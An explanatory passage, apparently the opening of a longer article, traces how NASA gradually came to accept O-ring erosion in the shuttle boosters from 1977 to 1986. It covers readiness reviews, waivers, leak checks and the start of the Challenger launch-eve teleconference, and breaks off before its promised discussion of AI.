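# Normalization of deviance: how unwritten safety norms drifted at NASA, and what this suggests for AI

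## The Shuttle's safety rules and the idea of an unwritten norm

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a group gradually comes to accept what it once treated as a departure from expected or safe practice. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), her study of why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on January 28, 1986. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, and its crew of seven died. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, and its crew of seven. Vaughan, who worked on the staff of the board that investigated the Columbia accident, argued that the same process had occurred again. Other writers have since applied the term to aviation, medicine and, in the last few years, companies that develop artificial intelligence.

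According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (2025), Vaughan was looking for a case of an organization breaking its own rules. The official report on Challenger seemed to supply one, because it described managers who knew of a flaw but launched anyway under pressure. In the National Archives, however, she found that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and consistently followed it. It makes sense to begin with the rules because NASA followed them, so what they said matters.

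### The rule and what people accept

A public swimming pool might have a written requirement of one lifeguard for every 20 swimmers. It might also have a formal procedure for exceptions, which lets the duty manager sign a form on a busy day to admit more people, for that day only, after checking that conditions are good. The staff would also have an unwritten number at which they would actually start to worry and shut the doors. That number is the pool's working standard, meaning what a group accepts in practice as good enough, whatever the written requirement is. A working standard is one kind of norm, a shared expectation about what is acceptable, which may be written or unwritten.

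Suppose that one hot Saturday the manager signs for 22 swimmers per lifeguard, and nothing goes wrong. The next Saturday, 24 looks like a small step because the manager now measures from 22. If each step raises the last accepted figure by a tenth, seven steps take the pool from 20 to 39, nearly double the requirement. There is a signed form for each step but none for doubling the number, and the notice on the wall still lists 20. This is an example of drift, a change in a working standard through small steps, none of which was meant to change the standard.

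A new cohort of lifeguards then starts in August. A cohort is a group of people who join an organization at about the same time and learn its practices from those already there. The longer-serving staff remember when a crowd of 22 needed discussion, but the August cohort have only seen crowds of nearly 40. They can read the notice, but they have learned from their colleagues to respond to it by signing a form.

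The pool manager may instead have watched closely at 22 and at 24 and found that the original rule was too cautious. In that case, the standard should change. Revising standards this way is a normal part of engineering, and Vaughan describes a design as a hypothesis, with flight as its final test. A moving standard therefore doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. The people moving it may have trouble telling whether they are learning or drifting, because their main evidence, at the pool as at NASA, is that nothing bad has happened yet.

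### The vehicle

The space shuttle was a partly reusable spacecraft that first flew in April 1981. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) describes its main parts. The crew rode in the orbiter, a winged craft about the size of a small airliner that landed on a runway. Three engines at the orbiter's tail burned liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen from the external tank, a 154-foot cylinder that NASA threw away on every flight. These engines supplied 15 percent of the thrust needed to reach orbit, and two solid rocket boosters on either side of the tank supplied the rest. The boosters burned for about two minutes, then parachuted into the ocean for reuse.

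Each accident began in a simple part of the Shuttle. The contractor Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments in Utah and shipped them to the Kennedy Space Center in Florida, where workers stacked them. The joints that workers closed there were called field joints, and a separate joint held the nozzle. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a secondary behind it, sealed each joint against the hot gas inside. On Challenger's last flight, a field joint on the right booster leaked.

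The foam insulated the tank, which held hydrogen at minus 423 degrees Fahrenheit. Without it, the propellants would have boiled, and ice would have built up on the outside, where it could break off and hit the orbiter. Workers sprayed the tank with an inch or two of foam and shaped thicker pieces by hand around certain fittings, including the bipod, the forward attachment between tank and orbiter. A piece of foam from the bipod area struck Columbia's left wing during launch and opened a breach that let in superheated air on reentry.

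NASA had written requirements against foam loss. The specification, which the Columbia Accident Investigation Board reprinted, allowed no debris from the critical zone of the tank, apart from the normal wearing away of its surface under heat. Another requirement said the orbiter's heat shield had to withstand impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a US cent dropped from a height of one foot. Such a low limit made sense only if the tank met the debris rule. Foam came off on most flights, and the rule against it was still in the written requirements when Columbia was lost.

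### How NASA cleared a flight

No single person decided that a shuttle was fit to fly. The decision went up through a series of meetings called the Flight Readiness Review, which the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) set out in its report. There were four levels:

- **Level IV:** the contractors, who certified in writing that their own hardware was ready.
- **Level III:** NASA's project managers at the Johnson Space Center in Texas and the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, who received those certificates. Marshall was responsible for the boosters and the tank. Kennedy held its own review of the launch equipment.
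- **Level II:** the manager of the whole shuttle program, at Johnson.
- **Level I:** the Associate Administrator for Space Flight, from NASA headquarters, who chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

A Mission Management Team then took over 48 hours before launch and remained in charge until the crew had left the vehicle after landing. It met one day before launch to close any remaining work, hear about new problems and review the weather.

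The arrangement was thorough, but it depended on the lower levels to pass information up. People at Level I did not examine O-rings, so they knew only what Levels III and IV chose to tell them about a joint, in the form those levels presented it. The Commission found that NASA followed the procedure's steps for Challenger's last flight, but that several inches of readiness paperwork did not mention the O-ring problem.

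Underneath the meetings lay a classification of parts. Engineers went through the shuttle component by component, asked what would happen if each one failed, and assumed the worst conditions in doing so. They then assigned a label:

| Label | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|
| Criticality 1 | Loss of the vehicle or crew |
| Criticality 1R | The same, but only if a backup part fails too |
| Criticality 2 | Loss of the mission |
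| Criticality 2R | Loss of the mission, but only if a backup part fails too |
| Criticality 3 | Anything less |

The "R" stands for redundant. NASA changed the booster field joint's classification from 1R to 1 in December 1982, but most of the problem reports kept the old label. The Presidential Commission thought this might have led some managers to rely on a backup that did not exist.

NASA put the most dangerous parts on the Critical Items List. A Criticality 1 part by definition failed the written requirement for a fail-safe design, so NASA could use it only with a waiver, which is formal permission to fly without meeting a written requirement. Waivers were therefore part of the system from the beginning. The term is easy to misread because in ordinary English, waiving a rule means choosing to ignore it. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, Vaughan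 thought that members of the Commission had misread it this way and mistaken a regulated procedure for recklessness.

To keep a part on the list, engineers had to write a "Rationale for Retention". According to Vaughan, contractor engineers drafted this document with their NASA counterparts and set out the tests, analyses and flight experience that in their view ruled out a catastrophe. Government, contractor and safety engineers all had to sign it, so they had to settle their disagreements first or record them in the text. Because flight experience counted as evidence, each safe landing could strengthen the written case for flying the same part again. This was reasonable if the flight had tested the part's weakness, but if the crew had only been lucky, the written case became stronger even though the part was no safer.

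NASA also used launch constraints and waivers to deal with problems that turned up in service. A launch constraint was a formal hold, which NASA imposed when a safety problem was serious enough to justify not launching. Project offices had to report constraints to Level II, but could waive them for a particular flight. In 1985 and early 1986, the booster project manager at Marshall waived a constraint over an O-ring problem for six flights in a row without Level I or Level II knowing.

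An in-flight anomaly was a problem from one mission that NASA had to resolve, or show to be harmless, before the next. Having these two options gave managers considerable discretion. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that after a large piece of bipod foam came off in 1983, the orbiter managers closed the anomaly on the grounds that workers had repaired the orbiter's heat shield. The closing documents did not address why the foam had come off.

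Even NASA's terms for problems depended on past experience. The Presidential Commission explained anomalies as unexpected events or unexplained departures from what had happened before. By that definition, a fault becomes less anomalous each time it occurs, even if the specification forbids it. By the time of Columbia, NASA also used the label "in family" for a problem that people had seen before, analyzed and understood. Performance outside the written limits could also qualify, with specific approval.

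### "Acceptable risk" as a routine category

NASA classed every major part of the shuttle as an "acceptable risk," a phrase that looks damning after an accident when a document applies it to the part that failed. Vaughan records that in March 1981, before the first flight, all four levels of the readiness review certified the boosters, the orbiter, the main engines and the external tank as acceptable risks. The Commission, though critical of NASA's safety program, listed the assessment of acceptable risks among the ordinary duties of safety staff.

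It is hard to see how the shuttle could have flown if NASA had not accepted some anomalies. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board put the failure rate of rockets at between two and five percent, whichever country builds them. The shuttle, with two losses in 113 flights, was just below that range. Problems short of disaster were far more common. In *Changing NASA* (2006), a chapter on the two accidents, Vaughan points out that the shuttle was an experimental vehicle and that many of its parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission. The scorched O-ring that an engineer saw in 1984 was one of many anomalies, and it stands out now because we know that an O-ring failure led to the loss of Challenger.

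One weakness of the category was that it gave no probability of failure. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* reports that NASA assessed shuttle risk qualitatively, and that the few numerical estimates of a launch failure differed from each other by a factor of more than a thousand. Engineers assigned criticality labels by the consequence of a failure, not its likelihood, so a joint could become ten times more likely to leak and keep the same label. A National Research Council committee that reviewed the system after Challenger noted that parts labeled 1 and 1R differed substantially in their chance of failing, and advised NASA to rank them by that chance.

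The definitions also conflicted. By 2003 an "accepted risk" was formally a known threat that NASA could not entirely remove and whose circumstances were unlikely to recur. A recurring problem should therefore not have qualified, yet recurrence helped a problem count as "in family". Foam loss recurred for two decades and was described both ways at different times.

In July 1982, after four flights, President Reagan declared that the shuttle would be fully operational from the next mission onward. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later judged that it had still been in early flight testing. Several safety offices lost staff or were reorganized in the years after Reagan's declaration. The Presidential Commission thought this was apparently because routine flights seemed to need less checking.

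NASA had strict written requirements, an elaborate procedure for exceptions to them, and a category of acceptable risk that covered the whole vehicle. The two accidents raise the question of whether a working standard can change a great deal without anyone deciding to change it. Vaughan argues that it can, and that the first acceptance matters most because it becomes the precedent for the next. The evidence for this has to come from the sequence of decisions, including what people compared each new problem with and what they thought they were approving.

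The other half is whether newcomers can inherit the change, taking the shifted standard for the original one. This is hard to establish. Newcomers may have learned to accept what their predecessors accepted, or they may have reached the same point independently because they work under the same budget and launch schedule. The two explanations call for different remedies, since teaching newcomers better would not ease the pressure of a schedule.

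## How O-ring damage came to be accepted, 1977–1985

When Morton Thiokol designed the joints of the shuttle's boosters, neither the company nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. In November 1985, on the 23rd shuttle flight, gas eroded O-rings in both boosters. Two weeks later, the headquarters readiness review was told that the flight had produced no anomalies. The main source for what happened between the design and that review is *An Accident Rooted in History*, a chapter of the 1986 report by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. An appendix to the report, *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, compares the damage on each flight with what managers told the next review. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of *Power to Explore*, a history of NASA's Marshall center, is more sympathetic to Marshall's engineers and managers and argues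 that the Commission dismissed their testimony.

### A joint that opened

Each booster segment ended in a steel tongue, the tang, that fitted into a groove, the clevis, on the rim of the segment below. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sat in the inner wall of the clevis. Workers packed putty into the gap between the segments to keep burning gas away from the O-rings. At ignition, pressure would push on the putty, and the air trapped behind it would force the primary O-ring into the gap between tang and clevis, sealing it. If the primary failed, the pressure would do the same to the secondary.

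Thiokol had copied much of this joint design from the Titan III, an Air Force rocket with a very good record. The Titan had one O-ring per joint, and its insulation fitted together tightly enough that the ring seldom took the full force of the gas. Thiokol added a second ring as a backup, and NASA's selection officials praised the idea in 1973. However, the second ring needed a longer tang, which bent more easily.

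Thiokol expected the pressure inside a burning motor to squeeze the tang and the inner wall of the clevis together and tighten the seal. In September 1977 engineers tested this by filling a motor case with water at about one and a half times that pressure. The joint opened by up to 0.052 inch, and both O-rings leaked. The steel walls had bulged outward but the thicker, stiffer joint had not, which bent the tang and clevis apart. Engineers called this joint rotation.

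Thiokol did not accept that the design was at fault. Its engineers had put the same case and rings through 20 cycles of pressure, and the leaks came only in the last few. They thought that the repeated squeezing had bunched up and cut the rubber, that this would not happen in a launch, and that careful assembly with metal shims would keep the joint tight. This explanation was possible, but Thiokol scheduled no further tests to check it.

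Several engineers at Marshall read the results the other way. Glenn Eudy, the center's chief engineer for the motor, wrote in September 1977 that the first choice should be to correct the design. In October Leon Ray called leaving it alone "unacceptable" and recommended a redesigned tang. Ray then drafted two memos, which his superior John Miller signed and sent to Eudy in January 1978 and January 1979. The first warned of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The second called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable", on these grounds:

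- The primary O-ring had to seal by squeezing into a wide gap, which violated industry and government practice.
- Joint rotation could lift the secondary O-ring completely off the surface it was supposed to seal.
- Thiokol's contract required seals that engineers could verify, and tests had shown that the secondary was not satisfactory.

The Presidential Commission found no reply from Eudy. In February 1979 Ray took the data to two O-ring manufacturers, who told him the gap was larger than anything in their experience.

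Ray and Miller lost the argument mainly because seven full-size motors fired on the test stand without leaking before the first shuttle flight. But these motors lay on their sides, and engineers crawled through them after assembly to pack extra putty into any holes. Nobody could do that on a booster stacked for launch, so the tests that reassured managers used better-protected joints than the ones that would fly. Power to Explore adds that Marshall's specialists knew liquid-fuel engines best, and that the center's managers deferred to Thiokol on solid rockets. Ray's group never recommended grounding the boosters. Ben Powers, a propulsion engineer, recalled that after being "turned down over and over" they accepted the joint and did the best they could with it.

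In 1980 a committee certifying the whole shuttle for flight asked for more tests, including full-scale firings with the propellant at temperatures from 40 to 90°F. NASA answered that its existing and planned tests met the intent of the request. That November it listed the joint as Criticality 1R, a rating for parts with a backup. But in the same entry NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify that the secondary O-ring would work as a backup once pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum.

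NASA's working standard for the joint had already changed before the shuttle flew. The joint was supposed to close under pressure, but NASA came to accept that it opened, provided it did not leak on the test stand.

### The steps

The table lists this first change and the ones that followed. NASA numbered its early flights in order, but from 1984 it used codes such as 41-B, the tenth flight.

| Step | What NASA and Thiokol had expected | What they saw | Reason for going on | Acceptable afterwards |
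|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure test, September 1977 | Pressure would close the joint | The joint opened and both O-rings leaked | Too many test cycles; shims and careful assembly would help | A joint that opened, if test firings did not leak |
| STS-2, November 1981 | No hot gas on the O-rings | 0.053 inch of erosion in a field joint | A hole in the putty, curable by better handling | No stated limit; the next readiness review did not discuss it |
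| Reclassification and waiver, December 1982 to March 1983 | A backup seal | Tests in which the secondary O-ring could lose its seal | The primary was enough, and the backup would usually work | A field joint with only one assured seal |
| STS 41-B, February 1984 | Better putty handling would end the erosion | 0.040 inch in a field joint, 0.039 inch in a nozzle joint | Worst case of 0.090 inch; a ring with 0.095 inch missing had sealed | Erosion below a calculated maximum |
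| STS 51-C, January 1985 | The primary O-ring would stop the gas | Soot behind primary O-rings; heat on a field-joint secondary | Very rare cold; erosion within past experience; the secondary had held | Some gas past a field-joint primary |
| STS 51-B, April 1985 | The primary would always seal | A nozzle primary that never sealed, eroded by 0.171 inch; secondary eroded by 0.032 inch | The leak check had missed a bad ring; raise its pressure | Some erosion of a secondary O-ring |
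| Launch constraint, July 1985 | No launch until engineers had dealt with the problem | More nozzle erosion on later flights | Damage "within experience base" | Flight under repeated waivers |
| Headquarters briefing, August 1985 | A sound backup in the field joint | A secondary that might not seal if the primary leaked | Leak checks at 200 psi; a redesign under way | The old joint, until the new one was ready |

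The erosion on STS-2 came from a hole in the putty about as wide as a pencil. Marshall told headquarters about the erosion but did not raise it at the readiness review for the next flight or enter it in the center's problem-tracking system. It was the deepest erosion in any field joint before Challenger's last flight, so managers could truthfully describe each later case in a field joint as no worse than what they had seen before.

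### The waiver of March 1983

In 1982 further tests convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary O-ring. On December 17 they changed the field joint from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1, so it needed a waiver of the fail-safe requirement. Under that requirement, which dated from 1977, the mission had to be able to succeed despite a failure in any subsystem except primary structure, heat protection and pressure vessels.

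Michael Weeks, an associate administrator at headquarters, signed the waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the launch of STS-6. Two NASA officials told the Presidential Commission that its purpose was to let that flight go ahead. Weeks denied any connection and said he thought everyone in the program had regarded the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things" they had. On March 17, while the waiver was still unsigned, Lawrence Mulloy, who had become Marshall's booster manager the previous November, told the headquarters review that the change was not an open item, according to the Commission's appendix.

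Most of the people involved still believed that the joint had a backup. Judson Lovingood, a senior Marshall manager, explained that the secondary seal would fail only if the parts were each at the wrong end of their permitted size and the primary seal failed after the joint had rotated. In every other case, he said, the joint had two seals. Glynn Lunney, who managed the shuttle program when NASA approved the waiver, had also assumed that there would be redundancy most of the time. Howard McIntosh, the Thiokol engineer who wrote the justification for flying with a single seal, told investigators that he thought the joint "was already 1R", the classification for parts with a backup.

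This view is consistent with the criticality label, because the label describes the worst case and Lovingood and Lunney were talking about the usual one. But neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver included their qualification, and the fail-safe rule existed for the worst case. The belief also affected later decisions. In February 1985, after gas had got past primary O-rings, the headquarters review accepted the risk partly because of "redundancy", although NASA had formally withdrawn its claim of redundancy two years earlier.

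### How the leak check probably made things worse

The original putty went out of production, and from the eighth flight, in August 1983, crews used a replacement that was harder to pack and protected the joint less well. It also interfered with the leak check, in which workers pumped nitrogen between the two O-rings after stacking the segments to see whether the primary ring would hold. At the original pressure of 50 pounds per square inch (psi), the new putty could hold back the nitrogen by itself and hide a faulty ring. Thiokol and NASA therefore raised the pressure, first to 100 psi and then to 200. Field joints were tested at 200 psi starting with flight 41-B, and nozzle joints followed over the spring and summer of 1985.

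At 200 psi the nitrogen blew through the putty, so the check tested the ring itself. The nitrogen also left holes in the putty, typically about an inch wide. At ignition a hole could direct a jet of burning gas at one spot on the primary O-ring.

The damage increased at about the same time. For nozzle joints, the Presidential Commission calculated that O-ring problems occurred on 12 percent of flights at 50 psi, 56 percent at 100 psi and 88 percent at 200 psi. For field joints, it counted one problem in the first nine flights and problems on "over half" of the missions after the increase. "Over half" looks too high, because the Commission's own list shows erosion or soot in field joints on five of the 15 flights from 41-B until Challenger's last, and signs of heat on a sixth. Six in 15 is still a much higher rate than one in nine.

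The numbers are small, with each nozzle percentage based on about eight flights, and the change of putty confounds the comparison. Junker (1998), a statistics course note, said only that it was possible that the higher pressure caused more failures. It seems fair to say that it probably did, because there is a known mechanism as well as a correlation. Thiokol's small-scale firings produced erosion when the putty had holes in it and none when there was no putty.

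Miller warned in February 1984 that the leak check might be displacing putty, and Brian Russell of Thiokol concluded in April that the higher pressure might increase the chance of erosion. The engineers kept the higher-pressure check because the alternative was to fly with rings that nobody had properly tested. That may have been the better option, but the joint now needed a safety check that was damaging its protection.

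### The margin of 1984

After 41-B, Thiokol filed a problem report on the eroded O-rings, and the subject finally entered the readiness reviews. On March 8, 1984, at one of Marshall's reviews for the next flight, managers first used the idea of "acceptable" erosion. They defended it with Thiokol's calculation that a jet could remove at most 0.090 inch of rubber, and with a laboratory test in which an O-ring missing 0.095 inch had still sealed at 3,000 psi, about three times the pressure in the motor.

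The difference is 0.005 inch, slightly more than the thickness of a sheet of paper and less than 6 percent of the predicted worst case. Mulloy later described the margin as wide because he was comparing different figures. A later test had shown that a ring could lose 0.125 inch and still seal, and the deepest erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inch. He called this a factor of two and a half, though it is nearer 2.4. He was using the worst damage so far, but the margin for the next flight depends on the worst damage possible, which Marshall had put at 0.090 inch in March 1984.

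The calculation also assumed that the damage came from a jet of gas passing through a hole in the putty and striking an O-ring that had already sealed. Because the gas can't get past a sealed ring, it fills the small space in front of it and stops flowing, which limits the damage. If the ring has not sealed, gas keeps streaming past its edge and removes rubber much faster. Engineers called this blow-by erosion, and the limit of 0.090 inch did not cover it. Mulloy told the Presidential Commission this when he explained why a later flight had exceeded the limit.

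The argument did not account for temperature. Cutting rubber away from a ring shows whether a thinner ring can hold pressure, but not whether a cold, stiff one can move fast enough to follow a joint that is opening. When engineers argued over the secondary O-ring in 1982 and 1983, they had also worked from the dimensions of the parts and ignored the effect of cold on rubber.

The calculation was also imprecise. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, the physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, examined the model used to predict erosion. Part of it came from ordinary physics, and the rest was a curve fitted to data on a similar material, with erosion rising as the 0.58 power of the heat. Some data points lay at twice the curve and others at half of it, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been no surprise. Doubling the worst case of 0.090 inch gives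 0.180 inch, almost twice the depth at which the ring had sealed.

Feynman objected to calling this a safety factor. If a bridge is built for a certain load, and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three. It has failed to perform as designed, even though it is still standing. Nobody had designed the O-rings to erode, so the depth of the erosion was weak evidence of how safe they were.

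Marshall's case had some support, since the test used three times the real pressure and the joints had held. Mulloy told investigators that the joint was working but not "performing to the standards that we set for ourselves", and that nobody had ever recommended stopping flights until the erosion was gone. But he had received at least one clear warning. On March 9, 1984, George Morefield, chief engineer of another booster contractor, wrote to him that if gas burned through the primary O-ring, it would damage the secondary O-ring through the same hole. Morefield thought this joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's, and proposed a panel to study whether it needed putty.

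Headquarters agreed to fly, but in April it ordered a formal review of the joints. It labeled the order "Outside the Flight Readiness Review", so no launch had to wait for the answer. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 and its final response in August 1985, after nine more shuttle flights. Power to Explore notes that the two senior officials who had pressed for improvements left NASA in the spring of 1984, and pressure from headquarters then eased. By September Mulloy was referring to "allowable" erosion in his presentations.

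### Cold weather and STS 51-C

STS 51-C lifted off on January 24, 1985, with its O-rings at 53°F, the coldest of any launch until then. O-rings in two field joints eroded, one by 0.038 inch and the other by 0.010 inch. Both depths were less than the erosion on STS-2, so the flight was unremarkable by the measure NASA had adopted.

However, hot gas had got past the primary O-ring in a field joint for the first time. In one joint, the gas had blackened the grease behind the ring along almost a third of the circumference and heated the secondary O-ring. Roger Boisjoly, an O-ring specialist at Thiokol, described a race in which the ring was eroding before it had finished sealing the joint.

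Mulloy sent Thiokol an urgent request for a full history of the problem. In February the company's engineers told Marshall that low temperature had increased the probability of blow-by, and that the next flight could behave the same way. They still concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable", partly because they did not expect to see another "worst case temperature change in Florida history" soon. The secondary O-ring had also survived, and although the engineers had always expected the primary to hold, they now took the damage to the secondary as evidence that the backup worked.

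Mulloy presented an 18-page briefing that mentioned temperature to the Shuttle Projects Office at Marshall. Nine days later, at headquarters, he presented only a chart or two, with nothing about the cold. According to Boisjoly, Mulloy had disputed that temperature affected the joints. Mulloy argued that erosion had occurred on warm days too, which was true. Nobody at NASA or Thiokol did the statistical comparison that could have settled the question.

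Thiokol did test the rubber. Its engineers squeezed an O-ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of an opening joint, and timed how long the ring took to regain contact:

| Temperature | Result |
|---|---|
| 100°F | The O-ring stayed in contact |
| 75°F | It lost contact for 2.4 seconds |
| 50°F | It had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the test ended |

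Thiokol reported these results to Marshall in a letter in August 1985. It estimated that the secondary O-ring had only a slight chance of holding if the primary failed more than a third of a second after ignition. By that estimate, a ring that took 2.4 seconds to recover at 75°F was too slow even at that temperature. Thiokol also wrote that it had no reason to suspect that the primary would fail after the ignition phase. NASA set no temperature limit for the O-rings.

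### STS 51-B and the launch constraint

STS 51-B flew on April 29, 1985, with its joints at 75°F. Thiokol did not take the left nozzle joint apart until June 25, after another shuttle had flown. The primary O-ring had eroded by 0.171 inch and had apparently never sealed. The predicted maximum erosion for the primary had been 0.090 inch, and Thiokol had since lowered it to 0.070. The secondary O-ring had held, but it had eroded by 0.032 inch, the first erosion of any secondary.

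Engineers blamed the leak check, which the nozzle joint had passed at 100 psi. They thought the putty had hidden an O-ring that was faulty from the start. Their fix was to test every nozzle joint at 200 psi, which would find faulty rings but also blow more holes in the putty. On July 2 Mulloy presented the problem to the headquarters review as "closed".

Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why anyone should trust the analysis for the field joint if it had failed for the nozzle joint. He replied that field joints already had their leak check at 200 psi, so the same fault could not go undetected in them. His answer addressed one way a primary O-ring might fail to seal, but not the problems of a cold ring or a rotating joint.

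In July, Mulloy and the problem committee at Marshall placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint, which Mulloy then waived flight by flight. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, a constraint could be lifted only if engineers had resolved the problem or had sufficient reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. But Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that a constraint meant checking at each readiness review whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". In practice, a flight could go ahead if the expected damage was familiar, even without a reason to think it would not happen again.

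The field joint, the kind that failed on Challenger, had no such constraint, and the nozzle joint's constraint no longer appeared in the tracking system by the last flight. In December 1985 Marshall asked Thiokol to close problems that had been open for more than six months. Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring erosion problem, although a team was still working on it. Asked why, Russell answered, "Because I was asked to do it." On January 23, 1986, five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem closed. Mulloy and the motor manager, Lawrence Wear, called this an error and said that the constraint had still applied. But because the system no longer showed it, Challenger flew without a recorded waiver.

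### The August briefing and the autumn flights

On August 19, 1985, Thiokol and Marshall gave headquarters a long briefing on the O-rings. It listed every known case of erosion and rated the field joint as the highest concern. The briefing paper warned that if the primary O-ring leaked, the secondary might not seal the motor. It recommended an "accelerated pace" for the repairs. It also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if all joints passed the leak check at 200 psi and met the other assembly requirements. NASA expected the permanent fix, a steel lip to stop the joint from rotating, to take 27 months.

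Headquarters was briefed on the O-ring damage, and the Presidential Commission judged the briefing detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight. But *Power to Explore* reports that Marshall evidently had Thiokol delete a sentence from the briefing saying that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse.

Counting the damage by joint made it look rare. The briefing reported erosion of five out of 111 primary O-rings in field joints and 12 out of 47 in nozzle joints. A later NASA chart gave six out of 171 and 16 out of 57, and noted that the only eroded secondary O-ring had lost just a quarter of the depth estimated to be safe. But each shuttle flew with six field joints and two nozzle joints. The Commission's list shows erosion, soot or heat on O-rings in field or nozzle joints on 12 of the 15 missions from 41-B to the one before Challenger's last.

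Some Thiokol engineers no longer believed it was safe to continue. On July 31 Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that flying "without fear of failure" had been a mistake. If what had happened to the nozzle joint happened to a field joint, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the crew could be lost. Thiokol set up a task force, but only five of its 2,500 engineers worked on it full time. In October Robert Ebeling, a Thiokol manager, began a report with the word "HELP!" He told colleagues he thought the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals, though he later admitted he had not told "the right people". Marshall officials said afterwards that they had not seen these memos.

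Meanwhile, the readiness reviews covered erosion less and less. After a nozzle O-ring lost 0.064 inch in August, the presentation at the headquarters review described this as "within experience base". In November, after soot appeared in two field joints, the presentation mentioned only nozzle erosion, "within previously accepted experience". The December report listed no anomalies. According to Mulloy, NASA had accepted erosion and expected it, so it no longer treated erosion as an anomaly to resolve before the next launch.

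### Whether the rules changed

The fail-safe requirement kept its wording from 1977 until the accident, but NASA waived it for the joint in 1983, through signed documents that anyone in the program could have read. On paper, the joint's classification became stricter when it moved from Criticality 1R to Criticality 1. Yet over the same years NASA came to accept erosion of the primary O-ring, then gas leaking past it, and eventually erosion of a secondary O-ring.

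But some of the written criteria changed. They had made no allowance for erosion because nobody had expected any. After March 1984 there was a numerical limit, approved by headquarters and supported by a calculation and a test. In 1983 the program office also relaxed its rules on which problems Marshall had to report, although Criticality 1 items were still supposed to be reported. The drift was therefore only partly unwritten. Readiness reviews recorded many of the steps, while the documents that set the top-level standard stayed the same.

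In the O-ring case, at least, people who remembered the original standard took part in replacing it, so the change is harder to blame on newcomers who did not know it. Ray and Miller were at Marshall from the first test until the accident, and so was George Hardy, who managed the booster project before Mulloy. Mulloy arrived late, but he told the Presidential Commission that nobody anticipated erosion when he took over, and agreed that its appearance had been a bad sign. Two years after the accident, he said that if there had been a fatal error of engineering judgment, it was accepting the damage on 51-B, where the primary O-ring was destroyed and the secondary was eroded.

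## The Challenger launch decision and its first explanations, 1986–1989

On January 27, 1986, crosswinds forced NASA to postpone Challenger's launch to 9:38 the next morning. At 2 p.m. the Mission Management Team heard that the temperature at the pad would stay in the low twenties Fahrenheit for about 11 hours. Its members discussed drains, eye-wash showers and the fire suppression system. Nobody mentioned the O-rings, which had never flown colder than 53°F. That evening Morton Thiokol's engineers advised against launching, but by 11 p.m. the company's managers had reversed that advice. Most of the evidence about these events comes from witnesses who testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, knowing that Challenger had been destroyed.

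### How the teleconference came about

At about 1 p.m. Lawrence Wear, the motor manager at Marshall, raised the first question about the cold. He asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried, given what it had reported after flight 51-C a year earlier. The question reached Robert Ebeling in Utah, who called the engineers together. He recalled that they were adamant, because the forecast temperature was far below any in their data.

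Ebeling telephoned Allan McDonald, who ran the motor project for Thiokol and was at Kennedy for the launch. McDonald obtained a forecast of 22°F before dawn and about 26°F at launch time. He told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, and to come back with a recommended launch temperature and the reasons for it. He wanted engineers rather than program managers to make the decision.

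After a short first call at 5:45 p.m., Marshall manager Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay, and he suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who managed the whole shuttle program at Level II. Lovingood's superior, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol had only raised questions that the right people should look into. Reinartz later confirmed to the Commission that the decision not to take the matter to Level II was his.

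The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and connected 34 people at three sites. Fourteen were at Thiokol's plant in Utah and 15 at Marshall in Alabama. The five at Kennedy included Reinartz, McDonald and Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager. The three sites had only a telephone line and faxed charts, some handwritten. Nobody from Level I or Level II took part.

### Thiokol's case for waiting

Roger Boisjoly's main argument was that cold would make the primary O-ring seal later. When the motor ignited, the primary had to move across its groove and seal before the pressure bent the joint open. Thiokol thought that if the primary leaked in the first 170 milliseconds, the secondary would probably take over. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds, a backup seal was doubtful, and after that it was unlikely. Cold slowed the primary by hardening the rubber and thickening the grease. Boisjoly compared the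 effect to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. He had been comfortable with earlier flights because he expected the primary to seal in the first period, and he feared that the cold would delay sealing into the second.

He also had physical evidence from the cold launch of 51-C. He had seen grease "black just like coal" behind the primary O-rings of two joints, in arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and Arnold Thompson, another Thiokol engineer, had been trying since October to get more data on how cold rubber recovers its shape.

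Lund then presented the recommendation, which was not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F.

The 53°F limit was a weak point because nobody had calculated it. It was the temperature of the coldest previous launch. Thiokol's tests in 1985 had found O-rings slow to recover even at 75°F, so the company had no particular reason to think a joint was safe at 53°F and unsafe at 50°F. Lund told investigators that they didn't know how much lower they could go. He was applying the same rule that the readiness reviews had applied to erosion, which was to stay within past flight experience.

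### Marshall's objections

Mulloy, Reinartz and George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, challenged the recommendation. The table lists the main arguments from both sides of the call and from McDonald's dispute with Mulloy at Kennedy, along with each argument's weakness.

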